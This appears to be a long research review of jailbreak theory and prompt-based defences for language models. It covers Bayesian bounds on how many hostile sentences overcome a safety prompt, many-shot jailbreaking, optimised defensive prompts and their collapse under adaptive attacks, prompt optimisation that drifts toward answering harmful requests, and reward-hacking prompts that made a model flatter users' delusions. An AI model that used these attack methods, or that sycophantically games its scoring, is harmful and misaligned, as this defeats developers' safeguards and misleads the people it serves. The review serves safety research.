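1. The bad component has some weight, so α is above 0.
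2. Its writing stays recognisable. However many sentences the bad component has written, its next one favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, where the evidence in a sentence is log( P₋ / P₊ ) given the text so far.
3. It behaves badly whatever it has read. After any prompt at all, the expected score of its next sentence is no higher than γ, a number below 0.

Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt of

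( log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 ) / β

sentences after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. In other words, it behaves almost as badly as its bad component.

The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. After the model reads s, the weight of the bad component is

1 / ( 1 + ((1 − α)/α) · P₊(s)/P₋(s) ).

If a prompt is sampled from the bad component, each sentence adds more than β to log( P₋(s)/P₊(s) ) on average. At least one prompt of any given length must match or exceed this average, and if it is long enough, it brings the bad component's weight close to 1. With a further assumption about variance, Wolf and colleagues show that most long prompts sampled from the bad component have this effect, so an attacker wouldn't need to find a rare one.

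### Adding an aligning prompt

For a model with an aligning prompt, Wolf and colleagues assume that the prompt comes from the good component and that four more conditions hold. The bad component must remain recognisable, by the same β, after any text that ends in a badly behaved sentence. Sentences from the good component must favour that component by an average of at most β′ per sentence. The variance of the total evidence must grow by less than σ² per sentence. Every badly behaved sentence must be more likely under P₋ than under P₊.

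If the aligning prompt has m sentences, then with probability 1 − δ there is a hostile prompt that overcomes it with

( log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 ) / β + (β′/β) m + (σ/β) √(m/δ) + 1

sentences. (The published statement has δ instead of ε in the first bracket, but the proof gives ε.) The important term is (β′/β) m. It means that the attacker's prompt needs to grow only in proportion to the developer's. Wolf and colleagues' estimates of β′/β run from 1.5 to 3, so each sentence the developer adds costs the attacker two or three more at most, apart from the square-root term.

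An optimised prompt doesn't quite fit these conditions. The limit β′ applies to typical sentences from the good component, but an optimiser could look for sentences that carry far more evidence than usual. Overcoming such a prompt might take more hostile sentences than the formula suggests. The prompt's evidence would still be finite, so enough hostile sentences will outweigh it as long as each one keeps adding β.

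### Eighteen sentences, or thirty

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Evidence in natural logarithms comes in units called nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each hostile sentence adds exactly 0.8 nats. With an aligning prompt worth A nats, the log odds of the bad component after n hostile sentences are

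log( α / (1 − α) ) − A + 0.8 n.

The starting term is −13.8. Without an aligning prompt, the odds pass even after 13.8 / 0.8 = 17.3 sentences, so the attacker needs 18 whole sentences. If A is 10, the attacker has to supply 23.8 nats, which takes 30 sentences.

| Hostile sentences | Weight of bad component, no aligning prompt | With aligning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | Under 0.00000001% |
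| 10 | 0.3% | 0.00001% |
| 15 | 14% | 0.0007% |
| 18 | 64% | 0.008% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 30 | Over 99.99% | 55% |
| 36 | Over 99.99% | 99.3% |

At 18 sentences, the aligning prompt cuts the weight of the bad component from 64% to 0.008%, so a developer who stopped testing there would see almost no failures. But after twelve more sentences, the model is more likely than not to behave badly.

Making the bad component rarer has a similarly limited effect. Without an aligning prompt, the attacker would need 35 sentences if α were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, because the number depends on the logarithm of α. Choosing the best of N answers doesn't help much either. Wolf and colleagues prove that it adds log N to the evidence required, so the attacker in this example would need about nine more sentences if N were 1,000.

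Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a real bad component, so they approximated one by fine-tuning a copy of the model on statements showing an unwanted trait. They sampled sentences from this copy and fed them to the original. For disagreeableness, the original began to behave badly after about three sentences, and an aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Across the experiments, they estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 nats and β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. The model was therefore much less inclined to behave badly at first than the one in the example, but each sentence was far stronger evidence for the bad component.

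### Do the assumptions hold?

Treating the model as a mixture assumes very little, because any probability distribution can be split into two parts. Wolf and colleagues suggest thinking of the parts as different sources of training text, some polite and some toxic. The stronger assumptions are that the bad part stays bad after every possible prompt and that its sentences always provide further evidence that they came from it. In discussing limitations, they say that whether real models split this way needs more study.

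Conversation poses a problem for the second of these. In a chat, the hostile sentences usually come from the user. A model may have learned in training that polite assistants often receive rude messages and stay polite. A rude message is then nearly as likely under P₊ as under P₋, so it is weak evidence of how the assistant will behave. The model's own refusals are also evidence for the good component. Wolf and colleagues allow for this in a separate theorem on conversations, where the user must also write enough to outweigh the model's replies.

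An attacker can get round some of this with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant has already behaved badly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used up to 128 such exchanges on Llama 3.1 8B. In each, the user asked whether the assistant would say a certain statement, and the assistant answered as a psychopath or narcissist might. As the number of exchanges grew, the model's own answers shifted towards the persona slowly at first, then quite suddenly, and then levelled off. The mixture theory predicts this S-shaped curve. A formula based on Bayes' rule predicted the model's answers in held-out tests with a correlation of 0.98. But the model only answered "Yes" or "No" to questions about personality, which is very different from giving practical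 help with a crime.

Bigelow and colleagues' results do not support steady evidence. Each further example counted for less than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar model and gives a formula for the tipping point. If n sentences supply g · nᶜ nats, with c below 1, and the attacker needs D nats, the odds reach even at

n = ( D / g )^(1/c).

Keeping the first sentence at 0.8 nats gives these numbers for the earlier example.

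| Evidence from n sentences | Sentences needed, no aligning prompt | With aligning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 n (steady) | 18 | 30 |
| 0.8 n^0.7 | 59 | 128 |
| 0.8 n^0.5 | 299 | 887 |

So diminishing evidence makes the same aligning prompt far more useful, but a long enough attack still misaligns the model. Wolf and colleagues also extend their result to evidence that fades as a power of the prompt's length. The result would fail if the evidence faded so quickly that its total stayed finite. For example, if each sentence supplied half as much evidence as the one before, the attack could never supply more than 1.6 nats.

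The theorem also assumes the attacker's prompt can be any length. Real models and products limit length, and Wolf and colleagues accept that such a limit could in principle act as a guardrail. In the steady example, a cap of 15 sentences would keep the bad component below 0.001% if there were also an aligning prompt. The cap would have to cover the whole conversation, since an attacker could otherwise spread the hostile text over many messages. Even then it wouldn't guarantee safety, because the theorem gives a length that is enough for an attack, and shorter attacks may exist. With the three or four sentences measured on Llama 2, any cap low enough to help would make the assistant useless.

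The theorem also doesn't include an input filter. The prompts in its proof consist of openly hostile sentences, which a filter could probably catch. To get past the filter, an attacker would need text that looks harmless but still favours the bad component, and the theorem doesn't show that such text always exists. Dutt and colleagues cite a cryptographic argument that it can exist, at least in specially constructed cases where no filter with limited computing power can tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

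Dutt and colleagues also argue that output filters leave a "harm floor". Their filters choose the safest-looking of several answers from a model. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of harmful outputs fell from 42% with one answer to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%.

Their proof is weaker than these figures suggest. It shows only that a filter that must pass on one of the model's answers can't reduce harm to zero, because there is always some chance that every answer is harmful. If each answer to a request had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, the chance that all 16 were harmful would be about one in a million. The plateau at 26% must therefore come from requests that the model nearly always answers harmfully, or from the filter's failure to recognise harm. The proof doesn't apply to a filter that can replace a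 bad answer with a fixed refusal, although such a filter would still need to recognise the bad answer.

### Training has the same weakness

The first theorem doesn't mention an aligning prompt, and Wolf and colleagues apply it mainly to models that have already had safety training. If training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, α is smaller but still above zero, so the attacker needs a longer prompt. In the formula, an aligning prompt worth 10 nats has the same effect as training that makes the bad component about 22,000 times rarer.

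Safety training may help the attacker in one respect. Wolf and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of Llama 2 without safety training and estimated a β about five times smaller. They conjecture that the training lowers α but also makes bad behaviour stand out more, so each hostile sentence carries more evidence. Their estimate of β is rough because they used a stand-in for the bad component.

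They recommend investigating activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Later results from Bigelow and colleagues suggest that steering has the same limitation. In their results, steering shifted the tipping point by changing the model's initial belief, and its effect added to that of the examples in the prompt. Steering away from a bad persona should therefore delay the switch, just as an aligning prompt does.

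Experiments on trained models mostly agree with the theory. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used a related formula to predict when examples in the prompt would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed, and its predictions were accurate in the models they tested. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, ran 56 jailbreak techniques against 32 trained models and found that role-play, prompt injection and gradient search were among the most effective. Role-play should work if a prompt can call up a bad persona, but it could also work because the model fails to recognise the request as harmful.

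The abstract of Wolf and colleagues' paper goes further than the theorem, claiming that, within the limits of their framework, a prompt can trigger any behaviour the model has some probability of showing. But a small probability is not enough by itself. If a model made a rude remark once in every million sentences, at random and regardless of what it had read, no prompt could make it rude more often. This model has no bad component in the theorem's sense, because a component that kept being rude would produce long runs of rudeness far more often than the model does. The theorem would therefore not apply to a model trained so that hostile text no longer made hostile replies more likely, even if such replies remained possible.

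## Prompts optimised to resist jailbreaks, tested by attackers who adapt

Wolf and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, enough hostile text can outweigh an aligning prompt, but their proof shows little about how well a prompt built to resist attack would work in practice. In 2024, three groups used search to build such prompts, and each reported that few jailbreaks succeeded against its prompts. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked one of these three defences with methods adapted to it, and succeeded almost every time.

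### Searching for the worst attack and the best defence

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, introduced a method called RPO. It looks for a suffix of 20 tokens, which the developer adds after every user message. Let p be the suffix, x a harmful request, and A(x) the set of jailbroken versions of that request. For any version x′, there are two losses:

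L_adv(x′, p) = −log P( harmful reply | x′, p )

L_safe(x′, p) = −log P( refusal | x′, p )

A loss is low when the model is likely to give that kind of reply. RPO's objective is

min over p of L_safe(x*, p), where x* = arg min over x′ in A(x) of L_adv(x′, p).

The inner part picks the version of the request most likely to get a harmful reply with the suffix in place. The outer part picks the suffix most likely to make the model refuse that version. Suppose with one suffix the model refuses two known jailbreaks 99% of the time and a third 40% of the time, and with another it refuses each of the three 70% of the time. The first suffix has the better average, but RPO would choose the second because its worst case is better.

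The search works as follows:

1. Take 25 harmful requests, add the current suffix, and apply three kinds of jailbreak: handwritten ones, garbled strings from a gradient search (GCG), and requests that a second language model writes and revises (PAIR).
2. For each request, keep the jailbreak most likely to get a harmful reply.
3. Use gradients to find promising replacements for tokens in the suffix, test a batch of them, and keep the one that makes refusals most likely.
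4. Repeat step 3 for 500 rounds, going back to steps 1 and 2 every 50 rounds.

A(x) in the formula contains everything an attacker could send, but the search covers three kinds of attack, which the program updates only about ten times.

Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof about unknown attackers, but it doesn't establish that RPO helps against them. Their measure of the benefit is the defended model's score under the attacks used in the search minus the undefended model's score under the new attack. This leaves out the defended model's score under the new attack, which a developer needs to know. In their discussion, they accept that protection may weaken if the new attacker is stronger than the one in the search.

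### A guard prefix and a soft safety prompt

RPO's search uses only harmful requests, so nothing in the objective penalises a suffix that makes the model refuse harmless ones. Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) adds harmless questions to the search. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, put a 15-token guard prefix before the user's message. Their program alternates between improving an attack string and improving the prefix, which it scores by

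α · L_benign + (1 − α) · L_refusal.

L_refusal is low when the model is likely to refuse the attacked requests, and L_benign is low when it is likely to answer ordinary questions correctly. A smaller α gives more protection but makes the model less useful.

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) first examines what ordinary safety prompts do inside eight small models. The models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without a safety prompt, and adding one mainly made them more likely to refuse both. For example, Llama 2's official safety prompt raised Llama 2 7B's refusals of harmless how-to questions from 4% to 21%.

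Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), starts with the words of a safety prompt, converts them to number vectors and adjusts the numbers to make a soft prompt. Let f be a measure of how inclined the model is to refuse, read from its internal state, and f₀ the same measure with the original prompt. The main loss is

−log σ(f − f₀) for a harmful request, and −log(1 − σ(f − f₀)) for a harmless one,

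where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training therefore makes refusal more likely for harmful requests and less likely for harmless ones. A further term keeps the rest of the internal state close to what it was, and without it the models' ordinary answers got much worse. When the researchers looked up the words nearest to the finished vectors, they almost always got the original prompt back, so a developer who checked the prompt this way would see no change.

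The table gives the share of attacks or harmful requests that succeeded in the first reports.

| Defence | Model and test | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | GPT-4, PAIR | 50% | 6% |
| RPO | Vicuna 13B, PAIR | 82% | 16% |
| RPO | Vicuna 13B, handwritten jailbreaks | 79% | 70% |
| PAT | Vicuna 7B, five attacks | 70.8% | 1.8% |
| PAT | Llama 2 7B, five attacks | 32.6% | 0.8% |
| DRO | Eight models, direct requests | 49.4% | 1.4% |
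| DRO | Eight models, GCG strings | 54.1% | 3.1% |

Much of DRO's effect comes from the handwritten prompt it starts with, which by itself cut compliance to 10.3% for direct requests and 13.3% for GCG strings. RPO was much less effective on a wider set of six attacks, four of which were not used in its search, and GPT-4's average fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%.

The reported losses in ordinary usefulness were small to moderate. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10, RPO lowered Vicuna from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-4 from 9.32 to 9.20. PAT slightly raised Vicuna's score but lowered GPT-4's to 8.77. DRO reduced refusals of harmless questions from 7.1% with its starting prompt to 2.0%, and left the quality of ordinary answers about the same.

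### What stronger attackers did

Two of the three groups tested their defence against attacks adapted to it. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker optimise against the RPO suffix, and PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose only from 16% to 20%. Mo and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of PAT, and the average success rate across four attacks on Vicuna rose from about 2% to 25%, still far below the 75% for the unprotected model. Zheng and colleagues used GCG strings made for Llama 2 on all eight models and did not adapt them to DRO.

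*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attackers who adapted to each one and had plenty of computing power. Against RPO, two automated methods succeeded 98% and 96% of the time. The paper also tested two handwritten defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistants that use tools, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Participants in a competition of over 500 people also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

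Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without these prompting defences. This is stronger evidence against the prompts than the success rates alone, because if a prompt had blocked some approaches, attackers should have had to use others.

The experiment tested whether each defence could be broken, however much work it took. It didn't measure how much RPO slows an attacker down, because attackers could still have reached a 96% success rate even if the suffix had doubled the effort they needed. PAT and DRO were not among the twelve defences. Mo and colleagues' own test suggests that PAT would do much worse against a determined attacker than its first results implied, but nobody appears to have published an attack of similar strength on either method.

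### Why fitting to known attacks fails

Suppose the shop optimises its system prompt against three known tricks for getting a refund, and the result blocks all three and 90% of all others. A test on those three would show an attack success rate of 0%. But someone who tried other tricks one after another would have a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 tries.

The search can also fit accidental features of its examples, much as the shop's complaint sorter learned a rule about light shelves. Such overfitting is more likely because the datasets of known attacks are small. In most uses of machine learning, an overfitted system is still somewhat useful because many new cases resemble the old ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that security can't rely on this, since attackers look for inputs unlike those the developer has already handled.

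RPO was meant to avoid this by creating new attacks during the search. A similar approach has made image classifiers more robust, but only to the kinds of attack included in their training. RPO used three kinds of attack, a tiny sample of what people can write in ordinary language, and updating them a few times did not make the sample representative.

Training the model against a fixed set of attacks has the same weakness. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a defence that changes the model's weights, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

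### Defensive prompts that change with the input

RPO, PAT and DRO add the same text or vectors to every message. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) propose DDPO, a defence that varies with the message. They find the layer of the model where internal signals best separate harmful from harmless requests. A small added network takes that layer's signals as input and produces one vector, which goes into the next layer as if it were an extra token. They train only this network, with the goal of making the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

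Obidov and colleagues compared DDPO with the three older defences on five open models, using 230 prompts for each of nine kinds of attack. They also asked 500 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as a request for help from someone who had "bombed" a test. The figures are percentages averaged over the five models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions answered | MMLU accuracy |
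|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 88.5 | 55.6 |
| PAT | 33.4 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| RPO | 27.7 | 67.8 | 39.4 |
| DRO | 25.4 | 89.5 | 39.7 |
| DDPO | 0.8 | 95.4 | 55.0 |

Here the older defences gave little protection even against fixed attacks. With RPO, attacks on Vicuna succeeded only 3.0% of the time, but the model answered just 11.8% of the harmless questions. On OpenChat, a model with weak safety training, RPO made no difference. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that their suffix strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, which would explain why it does little to protect a model that rarely refuses.

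Obidov and colleagues measured much larger losses on MMLU than the original reports did. For RPO on Llama 2 7B, they found a drop from 50.2% to 39.3%, while Zhou and colleagues found no loss. Researchers who propose a new method have less reason to tune the old ones carefully, so the true losses may be between the two sets of results.

Attacks on DDPO succeeded 0.4% to 1.4% of the time. Varying the vector seems to have been essential, because a single fixed vector trained on the same data let through between 9.5% and 79.3% of attacks, depending on the model. But the researchers report no attack adapted to DDPO. Their threat model allows for an attacker who has the model's weights, yet the test used ready-made prompts. The added network has to detect a harmful request before it can trigger a refusal, so it works much like a built-in filter. Nasr and colleagues tested four separate filters,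 and adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. DDPO may do better because it uses the model's own internal representation of the request, but the published results can't show this.

### Safety prompts that evolve with the model

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) is for assistants that carry out tasks with tools. It improves a safety prompt, a collection of short written procedures called skills, and the model's weights. The program runs the assistant on practice tasks and collects its failures, and another language model proposes a change to either the prompt or the skills. The program then tests the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps the change only if the overall score rises and neither safety nor ordinary performance gets clearly worse. Finally, the researchers train the model on tasks carried out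 with the improved instructions.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 4B. The injection success column comes from AgentDojo. The other two columns come from AgentHarm, which scores how far an assistant carries out harmful requests and how well it does on similar harmless ones.

| Set-up | Injections that succeeded | Harmful tasks, score | Harmless tasks, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.4% | 56.5 | 83.1 |
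| Evolved prompt, no training | 1.3% | 43.5 | 83.9 |
| Evolved skills, no training | 0.9% | 16.8 | 77.5 |
| Evolved skills and training | 0.8% | 12.3 | 71.3 |

The skills account for most of the improvement. Training lowered the harmful score by another 4.5 points but also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 6.2 points, so a developer might reasonably skip it.

Mao and colleagues did not use an adaptive attacker, but they did test the system on a separate benchmark with attacks not used during its development. Injections hidden in tool results succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 10.5%. Injections in the user's own message still succeeded 71.9% of the time, down from 89.3%. The low AgentDojo figures are weak evidence of security, since Meta SecAlign had also done well there until attackers adapted to it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of attacks limits what their system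 can learn to resist, and suggest that future work evolve the attackers too.

An adaptive test can also mislead if the attack is too weak. *RAISED* (October 2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, tested an automated attacker that learns from its successes. Against most of the defended models, the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks.

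### Cheap prompts as one layer of several

A defender of safety prompts can reply that most people who ask for something harmful are not security researchers with a large computing budget. The handwritten prompt in Zheng and colleagues' tests stopped about four-fifths of the direct harmful requests that the models would otherwise have answered. It adds very little overhead, and even RPO's suffix adds only 20 tokens to each message. Nasr and colleagues make a similar case for filters, which they consider limited but useful because they block some opportunistic attacks. On this view, a prompt is worth having as long as the developer doesn't rely on it alone.

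*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested this idea in November. The defence uses handwritten prompts, not optimised ones. It marks the user's message as data, as in spotlighting, and follows it with a reminder of the model's safety rules. The model then reads its own reply in a fresh context, without the user's message, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it looks harmful.

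The researchers tested 300 harmful requests on two small open models, first with a fixed benchmark prompt for each and then with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
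| Safety reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Llama, the reminder and spotlighting performed almost the same in the fixed test, but the attacker with ten attempts beat spotlighting almost twice as often as it beat the reminder. A developer who relied on the fixed test could easily have chosen the weaker defence.

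The layered defence still reduced the attacker's success under adaptive attack, but by less than in the fixed test. On Llama, the reduction was 82% in the fixed test and 75% when the attacker had ten attempts. On Qwen, it fell from 71% to 39%. The output check depends on the model's ability to recognise its own harmful replies, and Bayoumi and colleagues think this may explain the difference between the two models.

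Most of the attacker's gain came from making repeated attempts rather than from reading the model's replies. Of a sample of 100 requests to the defended Qwen model, 11 succeeded in the fixed test, 41 when the attacker could retry without seeing the replies, and 48 when the attacker could read them. These adaptive attacks are therefore much weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. The researchers describe their own figures as lower bounds because a real attacker could make more than ten attempts.

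Extra layers help most when they fail on different requests. On the fixed prompts for Qwen, using both input measures lowered attack success to 18.3%, only two percentage points below spotlighting alone. Adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues also point out that 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting under adaptive attack got past the reminder too. But the reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so this overlap is only moderately higher than chance.

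An earlier version of the defence applied the protective prompt only to messages that a classifier had marked as risky, to avoid affecting ordinary users. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The final version applies the prompt to every message, but it also refuses more often. The refusal rate for harmless questions written to look harmful rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The output check caused only a minority of these refusals.

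*DoubtProbe* (June 2026) tests another defence that checks requests instead of relying on a protective prompt, and reports better results on a larger model. The researchers ran three automated attackers against the full system on Qwen2.5 72B, with 100 harmful goals. The least successful attacker had a 4% success rate, and they accept that stronger searches can still find weaknesses. The attackers could adjust to the system's responses, but they were existing general-purpose tools. Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on such tools unless they are adapted to the defence, so a stronger attacker might well do better.

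## What happens to safety when a prompt is optimised for another goal

Most developers optimise prompts for accuracy or helpfulness rather than resistance to jailbreaks, and the search keeps whatever wording raises that score. Suppose the shop optimises its assistant's prompt for customer satisfaction. Customers who get a refund without an order number will give high ratings, so the search may well weaken the rule against such refunds, even though nobody attacked the system or asked for the change.

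### One search with three different scores

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested how much the choice of score matters. They used the optimiser TextGrad to revise the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" over 50 steps. At each step, GPT-4.1 answered ten harmful requests from a training set of 100, a separate reward model scored the answers, and GPT-4.1 revised the prompt based on the scores. The researchers measured the attack success rate on 300 other harmful requests.

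They ran this search with three scores. The table gives the attack success rate for the starting prompt and for the worst of the 50 steps.

| Score | Start | Worst step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first reward model | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Helpfulness, second reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |

When the prompt was optimised for the correctness score, the model answered about 80 of 300 harmful requests, up from about 24. With the first helpfulness score, even the worst prompt was safer than the starting one. After seeing the first batch of harmful requests, GPT-4.1 rewrote the prompt to put safety first, although its task was only to improve helpfulness. Its safety training may have contributed, but it made the prompt less strict under the other two scores, so the choice of score probably made the difference. Zhao and colleagues ran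 each search only once, so the difference between 0.16 and 0.18 is not meaningful.

### Why the prompt drifts

Zhao and colleagues think the first helpfulness score partly measures harmlessness, so refusing a harmful request can score well. A score for correctness alone gives no credit for refusing. The invented figures below show how the choice of score changes which prompt looks best when every request is harmful.

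| Prompt | Harmful requests answered | Average if answers earn 0.8 and refusals 0.2 | Average if answers earn 0.2 and refusals 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Starting | 8% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Loose | 25% | 0.35 | 0.65 |

In ordinary use, harmful requests are rare. If they made up 1% of the training data, replacing the starting prompt with the loose one would raise the overall score by only 0.001, too little for most searches to detect. But a search could still loosen the prompt to improve its score on harmless requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts have a greater effect on a model's willingness to refuse than on its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. An edit that stops the model from refusing harmless questions may therefore also make it answer more harmful ones. Zheng and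 colleagues saw the reverse, with safety prompts making models refuse more harmless and harmful requests alike. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether a correctness score causes drift when most of the training requests are harmless.

Text that an assistant accumulates from its own experience may have a similar effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that assistants became less safe as they stored lessons from past tasks, even though their weights didn't change. They also picked up shortcuts that had been correlated with success in the past. *SEABench* (2026) objects that comparing assistants before and after they stored lessons doesn't prove that the lessons caused the failures.

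### Falsified feedback and the worst of fifty steps

An attacker who can falsify the feedback the optimiser receives can do more damage. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, falsified feedback raised the attack success rate by up to 0.48, and still raised it by 0.10 when only a tenth of the training requests were harmful. Marking which text was user input cut one such increase from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the helpfulness score. This defence resembles spotlighting, which failed against adaptive attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Zhao and colleagues report no attack adapted to the defence they tested.

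All of these increases are measured from the starting prompt to the least safe of the 50 prompts that followed. Zhao and colleagues chose this measure because a developer might stop the search at any step. But a developer would normally use the last prompt or the one with the best score, so the measure overstates what a typical search would produce. For three runs with falsified feedback, Zhao and colleagues also report what appears to be the average harm rate over the whole search, including a GPT-5.1 run added in the conference version of the paper (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026).

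| Optimiser and model | Start | Average | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 7% | 18% | 54% |
| Trace, GPT-4.1 | 8% | 8% | 53% |
| TextGrad, GPT-5.1 | 1% | 2% | 24% |

Prompts optimised with Trace, a different optimiser, were on average about as safe as the starting prompt, but one led the model to answer more than half of the harmful requests.

In the first of these runs, whether the prompt allowed the model to refuse requests depended on how many passes had been made through the training data. After one pass, the prompt told the model to answer regardless of legal or ethical concerns. After two, it allowed refusals where the law or the platform's policy required them. After three, it forbade refusals again, and after four it allowed them for strictly illegal material.

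The worst of 50 results also reflects chance variation. If the true rate stayed at 8% and each test on 300 requests varied independently, the highest of the 50 results would typically be 11 or 12%. Chance therefore can't explain the rises of 0.16 and 0.18 in the runs with honest feedback. There are no averages for those two runs, so the typical effect could be much smaller than these figures, or close to them if the prompts with the best scores were the ones that refused least.

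### Adding safety to the score

The obvious remedy is to include safety in the score. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) searched over both the prompt and the surrounding code. They measured safety with requests that are dangerous only for certain users, such as an order for tequila from someone with hepatitis. Half of the safety score came from refusing these requests and half from helping ordinary users with the same requests, so a system that refused everything would score only 0.5.

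A search that optimised prompts for accuracy alone reached a safety score of 0.569. One that optimised for accuracy, safety and low cost together reached 0.781, and raised accuracy on other tasks from 0.478 to 0.539. Part of the safety gain came from written safety guidance for each kind of task, which only the second search had. Without that guidance, its safety score fell to 0.716. TextGrad reached a safety score of 0.747 and GEPA 0.669, although neither treats safety as a separate goal.

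A search that adds accuracy and safety into one score can still trade one for the other. A prompt with 95% accuracy and 80% safety would beat one with 80% accuracy and 90% safety. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) describes the alternative of picking the most accurate prompt above a safety threshold. With a threshold of 85%, the second prompt would win.

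Even a prompt developed for safety can include a risky permission. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested one that told the model not to refuse automation requests over concerns such as spam or copyright. With the full set of protections, GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate on harmful requests rose from 0.0% to 3.3%, and its completion of harmful tasks with tools rose from 4.2% to 8.3%. These increases could come from one or two extra failures in a few dozen tests, so they are weak evidence of harm. The success rate of injections fell from 18.0% to 10.0%. Anyone who read the prompt could have noticed the permission and questioned it.

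### Exploits written in plain words

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether reading an optimised prompt reveals reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring.

| Task | Flaw in the score | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
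| Hinted MMLU | Half of the questions contain a hint to a wrong answer, and the score rewards that answer | Follow the hint |
| Targeted Sycophancy | The score rewards agreeing with delusional ideas, but only for users who trust AI uncritically | Tell trusting users that they are right |
| Word Chain | A model has to link words through common phrases and criticise its own answer, and the judge reads the criticism | Leave out the criticism |

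GEPA optimised the system prompt for Qwen3 30B, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite it. GPT-5 then acted as a monitor, reading each prompt and flagging it if it described the exploit.

| Task | Prompts flagged | Flagged prompts that led to the exploit in at least 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 603 of 632 | 85% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 36 of 86 | 78% |
| Word Chain | 31 of 99 | 87% |

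The low counts for the last two tasks are largely due to searches that never found the exploit. In Targeted Sycophancy, 47 of the 86 prompts produced the exploit in at most 20% of cases, and the monitor flagged only two of those prompts. Prompts that caused frequent reward hacking usually described it in detail. The highest-scoring sycophancy prompt told the model to check the user's history for signs of blind trust and to assure trusting users that science supported their intuition. With this prompt, Qwen agreed with the delusions of trusting users 92% of the time.

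False alarms were common only on Hinted MMLU, where the monitor flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely led to the exploit. Most of these 30 did tell Qwen to repeat an earlier answer, but the user's message told it not to rely on that answer, and Qwen didn't reliably follow the prompt. Developers therefore need to test whether a model follows a prompt as well as read it.

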